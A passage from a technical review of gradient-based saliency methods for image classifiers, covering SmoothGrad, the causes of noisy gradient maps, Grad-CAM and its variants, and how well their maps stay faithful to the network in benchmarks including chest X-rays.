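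Fifty copies would give only a rough answer here. The slopes have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average of fifty typically misses by about 1, which is as large as the answer itself. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof that SmoothGrad's error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many copies. Real models may need fewer copies than the ripple. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) reports experiments, including some on online shopping and finance data, in which SmoothGrad converged with far fewer copies than the theory predicted, and converged faster when $\sigma$ was small.

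SmoothGrad does very little about saturation. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has a slope of 1 below $x = 1$ and 0 above it, so the smoothed slope at $x = 2$ is the probability that a noisy copy falls below 1. If $x$ can range from 0 to 2, setting $\sigma$ to 10 per cent of that range gives a slope of about 0.0000003, and 20 per cent gives 0.006. The average slope under Integrated Gradients was 0.5. A larger $\sigma$ would let the copies reach the rising part of the function, but the map would then mostly describe inputs very unlike the one in question.

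SmoothGrad makes the slope change more gradually at a threshold. The slope of $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ jumps from 0 to 1 between $x = 9.9$ and $x = 10.1$, but with $\sigma = 0.5$ the smoothed slope rises only from 0.42 to 0.58.

### Two hundred photographs

Smilkov and colleagues tried SmoothGrad on Inception-v3 and on a small network for handwritten digits. Judging by eye, they found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked best, though the ideal amount varied from image to image. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

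The recommended noise is much stronger than the noise that motivated the method. The gradient at one pixel swung under noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which nobody could see. Noise of 10 per cent is at least ten times as strong and makes a photograph visibly grainy. The plot of these swings is a good reason to average over indistinguishable images, but SmoothGrad averages over images that a person can easily tell apart.

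For their main comparison, the SmoothGrad researchers inspected a random sample of 200 photographs and judged each map by whether its highlights fell on the object. SmoothGrad's maps were consistently better than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed, especially on photographs with a uniform background. SmoothGrad improved most on those same photographs. The researchers could not explain this pattern, but suggested that random noise may affect some textures more than others. If so, the cleaner maps would have a different cause from the one they proposed.

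They also looked at photographs with two recognisable objects. They computed a map for each class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects best, though they again judged this by eye on a handful of pictures.

All of this concerns how good the maps look, and Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth to compare them with. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* later ran a retraining test, in which SmoothGrad's ranking of pixels did about as well as a random one.

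### Absolute values and the brightest one per cent

A gradient map contains positive and negative numbers, but Smilkov and colleagues found that ImageNet maps looked clearer when they displayed only the absolute values. They argue that the sign depends on the setting. A dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. Handwritten digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient does indicate support for the class, and the sign is worth keeping.

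Dropping the signs also changes how noise looks. If the slopes in a patch of background scatter evenly around zero, a signed map shows a mix of positive and negative values that the eye tends to average out. The absolute values average about 0.8 of the standard deviation, so the same patch looks bright in an unsigned map.

In SmoothGrad, the order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. The signed slopes of the rippled line average 1, but their absolute values average 6.4, because the ripples add up instead of cancelling. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

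The second display choice is to cap outliers. A few pixels usually have far larger slopes than the rest, and if the brightest colour goes to the largest slope, the map can come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore set every value above the 99th percentile to the value at that percentile. For an image 224 pixels on a side, about 500 pixels then share the maximum brightness, however much their original values differ. The map no longer shows the order of the pixels that the method ranks as most important.

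So much of the difference between a black rectangle and a recognisable gazelle comes from the plotting code. This does not undermine comparisons that treat every method the same way, but it makes maps from different papers hard to compare. Such choices also affect numerical tests. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient-based methods consistently depended on taking absolute values, and their results varied depending on whether they explained the class score or the probability.

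### Whether SmoothGrad smooths

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, denied that SmoothGrad makes the gradient smooth. They expanded the average as a Taylor series. With one input, and $g$ for the plain gradient, the series begins

$$\hat{g} = g + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} g'' + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} g'''' + \dots$$

They saw the gradient followed by higher derivatives, found no term that stood for smoothing, and concluded that SmoothGrad works in some other way.

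The conclusion does not follow, because this series is the expansion of a Gaussian blur. For the ripple $g = 10\cos(1000x)$, differentiating twice multiplies $g$ by −1,000,000, and with $\sigma = 0.01$ the whole series adds up to $e^{-50} g$, so the higher derivatives cancel the ripple. The expansion also suits ReLU networks poorly. Their raw class scores are piecewise linear, so the higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the series would imply that averaging changes nothing.

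Their other result, about VarGrad, is sounder. VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean, and they found that it does not depend on the gradient itself. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so VarGrad gives all of its inputs a score of zero, including those that determine the output.

A more practical worry is that the blurred function's map can resemble that of another classifier. In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen computed SmoothGrad maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and compared them with the plain gradients of a second ResNet-50, trained to resist small changes to its input. The similarity between the two sets of maps increased with the number of noisy copies, by a factor of up to about 1.4 on average. In one example, the structural similarity rose from 0.52 with no smoothing to 0.74 with 800 copies.

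Bansal and colleagues warn that this may mislead people about which classifier they are looking at. The warning seems fair, though some of the convergence is unsurprising. Two smooth maps of the same goblet will resemble each other more than a smooth map resembles a speckled one, and averaging a function over noisy images makes it less sensitive to noise.

They also found that the maps are highly sensitive to $\sigma$, and more sensitive to $n$ than they appear. Maps made from 50 and 800 copies can look the same, but in their example the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two was more than five times as large for the ordinary network as for the resistant one. Reading individual pixels requires many more copies than viewing the overall picture.

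### Four explanations

By 2019 there were several accounts of the noise and little evidence for any of them. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* complained that researchers had built numerous attribution methods on causes that nobody had rigorously verified. If the causes were wrong, the methods might be too. It listed three existing explanations and added a fourth:

- The map is truthful, and the network really does rely on the scattered pixels.
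- The slope varies rapidly from point to point, because ReLUs and similar units make the class score a patchwork of linear pieces.
- The class score has saturated, so the important pixels have small slopes.
- Irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs along with relevant ones, and the backward pass returns slopes to both.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Saturation explains speckle least well. It can dim the object and so make the background look brighter, but it cannot explain the gradients in the background.

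### Shattered gradients

The clearest mathematical account of rapidly varying slopes came from research on training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained networks that map one number to another, with random weights and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the plot of the slopes looked like a random walk, in which neighbouring values are similar. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value cannot be predicted from the one before.

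The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if all its ReLUs are on. Balduzzi and colleagues consider two inputs for which each unit has a 1/2 chance of being on for either input and a 1/4 chance of being on for both. A unit that is on for the first input therefore has a 1/2 chance of being on for the second. If all the units on a path through $L$ layers are on for the first input, the probability that they are all on for the second is $1/2^L$, which is also the correlation between the two gradients. For 24 layers, this is about 0.00000006.

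Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, slow this loss of correlation because they pass every input through. In the simplest such network with $L$ layers, the correlation is $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.001 for 24 layers. With the normalisation and rescaling that some of these networks use, it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$.

This does not establish that shattering causes speckled saliency maps, for two reasons. The analysis applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to lessen in training. It also concerns pairs of inputs that switch units on almost independently, whereas two photographs that look identical will share most of their active units. The theorem does show that the architecture produces sharp swings in the gradient before the network has learned anything, so any swings that remain after training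 need not encode anything about gazelles.

### The random patch in the corner

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* tested the truthful explanation directly. The team took CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and covered the upper left corner of every training image with a patch of 10 × 10 random pixels. They used the same patch for every image, so it could not help to tell the classes apart. They trained a network on these images, and its accuracy hardly changed. The gradient maps still had nonzero values on the patch, consistently across the test images. (BlockMNIST, a later dataset, pairs digits with uninformative blocks in a similar way.)

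Most of the other methods also gave the patch substantial scores, but DeepLIFT and the team's proposed method gave it very low ones.

The experiment shows that a pixel can be bright even if it carries no information about the class, but this does not mean the gradient was wrong. The patch never varied, so nothing in training pushed the network to ignore changes in it, and altering the patch may well alter the class score. The gradient correctly describes that sensitivity. Gradients of DNA networks have the same problem in directions that no real sequence can take. The team also cautions that the result does not show that all noise is irrelevant.

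To test their own explanation, they covered parts of the network's internal feature maps on 100 images. Covering features on the object reduced the margin of the correct class much more than covering features in the background. Yet background features seemed to survive the ReLUs about as often as object features. They judged how often features survived by eye and left the counting to future work, so this is the weaker half of the argument.

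Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, filters the backward pass. It lets a slope pass back through a ReLU only if the unit's activation times that slope exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \mathbb{1}\left(a_i^{(l)} R_i^{(l+1)} > \tau\right) R_i^{(l+1)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the activation and $R_i^{(l+1)}$ is the slope arriving from the layer above. In most of the experiments, the threshold was the 98th percentile at each layer, so only the top 2 per cent passed through. The maps had almost no background noise, even compared with other methods' maps trimmed to a similar sparsity. The team traced the difference to irrelevant features whose slopes were small in the upper layers but became large through repeated multiplication on the way down.

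With $\tau = 0$, RectGrad is guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. The team argues that the higher threshold avoids guided backpropagation's known failings, and RectGrad's maps did change when a small, deliberate change to the image altered the predicted class. But a rule that discards 98 per cent of the units at every layer would produce sparse maps whatever the cause of the noise, so the clean maps are weak evidence for the team's explanation of it.

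### Networks with cleaner gradients

If the speckle came only from the method, changing the network would not remove it. In fact several changes to the network do.

Smilkov and colleagues found that a network trained on noisy images had cleaner maps even without SmoothGrad, and that combining the two gave the cleanest maps. Adversarial training has a stronger effect. At each step, it looks for a small change to the training image that makes the network's error as large as possible, then trains the network on the changed image. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that maps for such networks were sparse and followed the outlines of objects, while maps for ordinary networks stayed noisy even when SmoothGrad averaged over 100 noisy copies. Bansal and colleagues saw outlines in the plain gradients of adversarially trained networks.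 These gradients were also more consistent under added noise, with a rank correlation about 36 times that of ordinary networks.

The networks that produce the cleaner maps use different features of the image. Zhang and Zhu changed the textures in photographs from Caltech-256 but kept the shapes. The ordinary network still recognised 16.8 per cent of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, compared with 22.1 per cent for the most lightly adversarially trained network. A deliberately undertrained network recognised only 9.8 per cent, so poor training does not explain the adversarially trained network's higher score. Adversarial training evidently shifts the network from texture towards shape, and its maps show shapes. It also reduces accuracy on normal photographs, from 83.3 per cent to between 79.1 and 66.4 per cent, depending on the size of the changes the network learned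 to resist.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, changed only the ReLU. They replaced it with SoftPlus, a curve with the same overall shape and a rounded corner:

$$\text{SoftPlus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the corner, and in the limit the curve is a ReLU. They measured how fine-grained each map was by the average spatial frequency of its pattern, where a higher value means more speckle. On four sets of images, and over ten random starts for each, sharper corners gave more speckled gradients. For a plain convolutional network on ten ImageNet classes, the results in their units were:

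| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.202 | 0.196 |

The SoftPlus network's plain gradient was smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network, and applying SmoothGrad to it removed almost nothing. SmoothGrad also barely changed the value for a pretrained vision transformer, from 0.222 to 0.221. These results are good evidence that the ReLU's corner produces much of the speckle, as Smilkov and colleagues had guessed.

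Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the drop from 0.390 to 0.286 as a loss of faithfulness, which they call the explanation gap. In their view, SmoothGrad explains a surrogate for the original model, and the gap estimates how far the surrogate's gradient has moved from the original's. But the plain gradient gets a perfect score by definition, so the measure can show how much a method has changed the gradient but not whether the gradient was a good explanation to begin with.

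Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) found a more mundane source of the noise. Many networks shrink their feature maps with a convolution that moves two pixels at a time, which applies different weights to neighbouring pixels. For example, a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 produces a gradient of −1 at one pixel in every four and 1 at the rest, even when the image is uniform. This regular pattern appears as a checkerboard in gradient maps of the hidden layers.

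Herdt and colleagues trained replacement layers that imitate the originals without skipping pixels. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.15 to 76.05 per cent, and the maps became smoother. But when they deleted the highest-scored pixels, the class score held up better than before, by 11.8 per cent on average over the ImageNet networks with DeepLIFT maps, which is evidence against the smoother maps. They think the original network may really rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours, in which case at least part of the grid pattern in the original maps was accurate.

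*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training with a blur inside the network. In a study, 65 people rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and more trustworthy. These ratings measure visual appeal, not whether the maps are faithful to the network.

### Slopes that the classification does not fix

The corner patch showed that training can leave the slopes of some pixels unconstrained. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) proved more broadly that one can add the same function of the image to every class score without changing any probability, because the softmax step depends only on the differences between scores. The gradient of that function then appears in every map.

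Suppose a classifier has two classes with scores $2x_1$ and 0. The slopes of the first score are 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Adding $100x_2$ to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, but the slopes become 2 and 100, so in the map, $x_2$ appears fifty times as important as $x_1$.

The usual training objective depends only on probabilities, so it does not penalise such a shared term. Nobody adds one on purpose in ordinary training, and the proof does not establish how large the accidental ones are. The proof also raises the question of why gradient maps show objects at all. The paper hypothesises that the class scores of a standard classifier implicitly define a model of what images in each class look like, and that gradients have visible structure when that model matches the real images. Its experiments support this. Structure in a gradient map would then partly reflect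 what the network has learned about images in general, and only partly how it separates the classes.

Taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores removes the arbitrary term they share. Taking the gradient of a probability also removes it, but introduces saturation, because that gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confident.

### Thirty training runs

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can give different maps. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) reports an experiment with 30 copies of ResNet-18, trained from different random starts on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. All reached between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent accuracy. For each image, the team averaged the 30 gradient maps, computed the standard deviation at every pixel, and divided the overall size of the average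 map by that of the standard deviation map. A ratio below 1 means that the part of a single network's map that is specific to its training run is larger than the part it shares with the others.

They repeated this with other networks and methods. The last column combines SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, and its figures come from smaller samples of images:

| Data and network | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Both methods combined |
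|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Imagenette, VGG-19 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-101 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Every figure is below 1. Adding SmoothGrad helped somewhat on CIFAR-10 but not on Imagenette. The differences between runs went beyond fine grain. For one picture of a golf ball, the area that a single network's map highlighted barely overlapped with the average map.

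Starting every run from the same weights and varying only the order of the training images raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, so both the initial weights and the image order contribute to the disagreement between networks. In smaller experiments, the ratio rose with wider layers and fell with depth, and introducing ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it most. The Imagenette VGG-19 used SoftPlus instead of ReLU, but its ratio was no better than ResNet-18's. Smoothing the ReLU's corner evidently reduces the speckle within a map without making different networks' maps agree.

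Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many networks, which improves the ratio by a factor of about 5.5 for 30 networks. This makes sense for someone who trains a classifier to learn about the data, such as a pathologist who wants to know which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a tumour. It is less suitable for explaining one particular network, because each of the 30 maps may accurately describe its own network, and averaging would remove what distinguishes that network from the rest.

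### Where the noise belongs

The evidence allows a firmer answer about the cause of the noise than *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives. That paper still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes features that the network has learned or comes from the attribution method, and then applies SmoothGrad to its own maps.

Backpropagation computes the slopes exactly, apart from rounding, so it adds no random error. The swings come from the network, and smoothing the ReLUs, replacing the downsampling layers or training the network to resist adversarial changes alters them. In this sense the truthful explanation is right, and a speckled map accurately records how the class score responds to tiny changes in the input.

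The map is partly at fault because it presents those responses as a ranking of what the network used. A pixel can have a steep slope because of a small fluctuation in the class score that vanishes over any larger change, because the pixel never varied in training, or because of a term that every class shares. None of these explains why the photograph got its label. The plotting code makes this worse by dropping the signs and capping the largest values.

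SmoothGrad removes the ripples, but nothing in its design removes a constant patch or a shared term. Either can have a steady slope across all the noisy copies, and averaging doesn't change a steady slope.

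## Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer and computes its map there. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted a map that changes with the class and works for any convolutional network without retraining. They complained that pixel-level maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph looked nearly identical. Their maps also have almost no speckle, although they did not set out to fix saturation or noise.

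### Class activation maps

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla et al., 2015). A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, small grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Some networks, including GoogleNet, finish by averaging each feature map over all its positions, multiplying the average by a weight for the class, and adding up the products.

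Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$ and $w_k^c$ its weight for class $c$. Leaving out the bias and the constant from the averaging, the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \right)$$

We can swap the two sums because everything here is linear. The bracketed term is then the contribution of one position to the class score, and the grid of these contributions is the class activation map (CAM). The map's values add up to the score, so it satisfies completeness at the level of the grid.

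The formula does not apply to classifiers with dense layers between the last feature maps and the class scores, which many had at the time. Zhou and colleagues removed the dense layers, added the averaging step and retrained. This usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, but AlexNet's error rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, and they added two convolutional layers to bring it back down. On ImageNet's localisation task, with five guesses per image, the modified GoogleNet had an error of 43.0 per cent, compared with 50.6 per cent for gradient maps from the original network.

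### From class weights to average gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the class weight with a gradient, which exists whatever the later layers look like. They run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in the last feature maps. Averaging the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each feature map gives that map one weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

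They then add up the weighted feature maps and keep only the positive part:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

The last step enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation. In a network with Zhou and colleagues' architecture, $\alpha_k^c$ is the class weight divided by a constant. Rescaling the map for display removes the constant, so in such a network Grad-CAM and CAM differ only in the ReLU.

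The ReLU removes positions that count against the class, which Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned probably belong to other objects. Removing the ReLU raised the error in locating the top predicted class from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent, while using the absolute values of the gradients lowered it slightly, to 58.2 per cent. The researchers still kept the signs because the maps looked a bit worse without them and because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test barely measures how well the maps tell classes apart.

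### Why the maps look clean

For VGG-16, the grid has 14 × 14 = 196 positions, while the photograph has 50,176 pixels. Each position covers a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and the interpolation blends neighbouring patches smoothly, so the map cannot show a speck the size of a single pixel.

The averaging also reduces noise in the gradient. If the 196 slopes for one feature map varied independently around their mean, the standard deviation of their average would be only a fourteenth of that of a single slope.

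Grad-CAM's backward pass is also much shorter. In VGG-16 it crosses three dense layers and none of the 13 convolutional layers, and in a ResNet it crosses no ReLU. It therefore avoids the ReLU kinks and skipped pixels of the earlier layers, which produce much of the speckle in pixel-level gradients. The gradients between the image and the last feature maps are just as jagged as before, but Grad-CAM doesn't use them.

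Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison of layers fits this account. Localisation got steadily worse as they moved Grad-CAM to earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. In a 200-layer ResNet, it failed to locate the object when applied to blocks before a step that shrinks the feature maps. They attribute this to the features in early layers, which respond to small local patterns rather than whole parts of an animal.

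Grad-CAM loses fine detail because it stops at a convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. Its map can show that the network used the cat but not whether it used the stripes, and the coarse grid can miss thin objects such as bicycles. To restore the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by guided backpropagation and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. This method does go back to the pixels, and it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, which Grad-CAM passed.

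### The original experiments

The paper offers more numerical evidence than most of its predecessors did. In the localisation task, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest region above 15 per cent of the map's maximum. They compared their errors with those of other methods, including a contrastive version of Excitation Backprop:

| Method | Error, one guess (%) | Error, five guesses (%) |
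|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, VGG-16 | 61.12 | 51.46 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop, VGG-16 | 70.92 | 63.04 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 |
| CAM, modified VGG-16 | 57.20 | 45.14 |

At localisation, Grad-CAM beat the plain gradient by about 5 points and roughly matched CAM, without reducing classification accuracy. As with the 2013 contest entry, good localisation does not show that the maps are faithful.

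In the Grad-CAM paper's test of whether maps distinguish classes, 43 online workers saw maps for photographs containing two labelled categories and had to say which category each map depicted. They were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Multiplying by Grad-CAM clearly added information about the class, but the workers still misjudged nearly four in ten of the combined maps, and they never saw a plain Grad-CAM map.

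In the trust study, 54 workers compared AlexNet with VGG-16, the more accurate network, on photographs that both had classified correctly. Workers saw a map from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so most of the preference for VGG-16 was present without Grad-CAM. Workers would also rate a network as more reliable if its maps looked tidier, whether or not the maps described it correctly.

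Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness directly in only one experiment. They slid a mask over each of 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the class score changed at each position, and compared this occlusion map with the attribution maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for contrastive Excitation Backprop, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Their conclusion that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods is too strong for correlations this low, and the comparison leaves out the plain gradient, gradient × input and LRP. Masking one patch at a time also misses redundant features, as with the saturated two-input network.

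A small case study is more persuasive. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. Its accuracy was only 82 per cent on a more balanced test set, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training set, accuracy rose to 90 per cent. The maps had suggested a specific fault that could be checked independently of them. Faces are also large enough for Grad-CAM's coarse grid to pick out.

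In another demonstration, Selvaraju et al. altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 was almost certain that it showed an airliner and gave "boxer" a probability of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, which they present as evidence of robustness. But each map is rescaled to its own maximum, so the dog looks equally bright whether the network gives "boxer" a high probability or almost none.

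### What the averaging loses

For one feature map with two positions, activations (1, 1) and gradients (2, −2), the average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives zero at both positions. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives (2, −2), which means the left position raises the score and the right position lowers it by the same amount.

Averaging can also highlight an irrelevant position. If the gradients are (2, 0), the average is 1 and Grad-CAM's map is (1, 1), so both positions are equally bright even though small changes at the right one don't affect the score. The element-wise product is (2, 0), which highlights only the left position.

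Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed using the element-wise product and adding it up over the feature maps:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

HiResCAM is gradient × input, with the last feature maps as the input. If a single dense layer connects all the positions to the class score, the score is a sum of weights times activations plus a bias, and the gradient is the list of weights. Each product of gradient and activation is then one term of that sum, so HiResCAM shows exactly what each position added to the score.

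How far the guarantee reaches depends on what follows the last convolutional layer:

| Layers after the last convolution | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, then one dense layer (ResNet, GoogleNet, DenseNet) | Exact | Exact, and the same map |
| One dense layer on all positions | Exact | Not exact |
| Several dense layers (VGG-16) | No guarantee | No guarantee |

So the choice between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM makes no difference for a standard ResNet. To find a difference, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in a single dense layer without averaging. They measured the distance between each map and the positions the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was zero for all 20 object classes, but only because its own formula defines the correct answer. Only Grad-CAM's distances, which ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, are informative.

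Their other results show unusually clearly that a map can look better without being more faithful. They showed 42 workers pairs of maps for 250 image and class combinations on the modified ResNet. Although Grad-CAM's maps departed from the network's calculation, workers more often judged their highlights smoother for all 20 classes and more focused on the object for 18. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, at 31.8 per cent compared with 29.1.

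The difference could mislead a doctor reading a chest scan. Draelos and Carin show examples in which Grad-CAM highlights the heart or the body wall for a lung finding, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs. They picked these as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

A Grad-CAM map can be exact for positions in the last convolutional layer without being exact for pixels. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph is accurate only if each position responds just to the pixels directly beneath it. In VGG-16, each position sits over a patch 16 pixels on a side but can respond to an area 196 pixels on a side, which is most of the photograph.

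### The same layer for every method

Grad-CAM and pixel-level methods differ in both their formula and the layer they are applied to, so comparing them directly confounds the two. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) separated these differences in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* by running every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18.

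They joined four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, computed a map for one class, and measured the share of positive scores that fell on the correct photograph. An evenly spread map would get a quarter. When applied at the input, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients placed positive scores almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it. When applied at the last layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM, which itself did very poorly at early layers. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage in finding objects therefore came from its usual application at the last layer.

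Rao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this test. The network processes all four photographs together, so if two of them show dogs of different breeds, features of one may really raise the score for the other. They therefore built a stricter version in which each photograph has its own classification head and cannot influence the scores for the others. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. If a method explaining one head's score attributes any of it to the photograph disconnected from that head, that attribution is certainly wrong.

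Grad-CAM highlighted both copies. The gradient on the disconnected copy is exactly zero, but Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map and applies the resulting weight to the whole map, as in the (2, 0) example. The gradient-based methods that skip the averaging almost never highlighted the disconnected copy. This is partly because a disconnected photograph always has a zero gradient, and it does not show that their scores within the correct photograph were right.

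Rao and colleagues also tried blurring the pixel-level maps. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients at the input located the correct photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer, once its maps were blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide, which is wider than each 224-pixel photograph. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores from 0.34 to 0.80, meaning they tended to succeed and fail on the same images. The noisy pixel maps evidently already contained much of the same coarse information as Grad-CAM's.

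Blurring was less reliable for gradient × input, helping on VGG11 but not on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres activations around zero. Rao and colleagues think the recentring scrambles the signs of the contributions, so that summing neighbouring scores no longer gives a useful result.

### Chest X-rays

Medical researchers use Grad-CAM to check whether a classifier bases its prediction on the diseased part of an image. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten common conditions. All seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*, an article for a radiology news site.

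Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on conditions that were small or had complex shapes. A coarse grid would produce this pattern even if the classifier had found the right spot. Grad-CAM also located conditions better when the classifier was more confident. A confident classifier may be more likely to have used the disease itself, in which case some of the poor maps correctly showed that the classifier had used something else. Like other localisation tests, the benchmark cannot separate these two explanations, but a poor map is a problem either way for a doctor who wants it to point out a lesion.

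Results are better in some other settings. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images, where 1 would be a perfect match. The few misses were mostly nodules that were faint or under 3 millimetres. Three radiologists' accuracy also rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent when they used the heatmaps, but they had already read each scan once without them, so some of the gain may come from the second reading.

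Researchers also still judge heatmaps by how plausible they look. For *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps a mean score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images that the network had classified correctly, so the review left out misclassified images, where a map would be most needed.

### Saturation after the last convolution

The layers after the last feature maps determine whether Grad-CAM's weights can saturate, and also whether HiResCAM's guarantee holds. In a ResNet, the class score is a linear function of those maps, so its gradient with respect to them is constant. VGG-16 has ReLUs between its dense layers, so its class score can stop responding to some changes in the maps.

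Suppose a feature map has two values, $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, and the score is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$, the saturated network from the DeepLIFT paper. Both gradients are zero, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give a blank map. Jung and Oh proposed LIFT-CAM, which weights each feature map by the sum of its DeepLIFT contributions. Here each contribution is 0.5, so the weight is 1 and the map is (1, 1).

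LIFT-CAM also changes the map where there is no saturation to fix. In a ResNet, a feature map's total contribution to the class score is its class weight times its average activation. LIFT-CAM uses this total as the weight and then multiplies it by the activations again. The weights add up correctly over the feature maps, but unlike in a plain CAM, the heatmap values don't divide the class score among positions.

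Integrated Grad-CAM instead uses the path from Integrated Gradients. In *Expected Grad-CAM*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024) argue that this method still underrates features that resemble the baseline. Their version averages over many baselines drawn from a set of real images and adds smoothing noise. They report that it significantly outperformed other CAM methods in a study with 19 quality measures.

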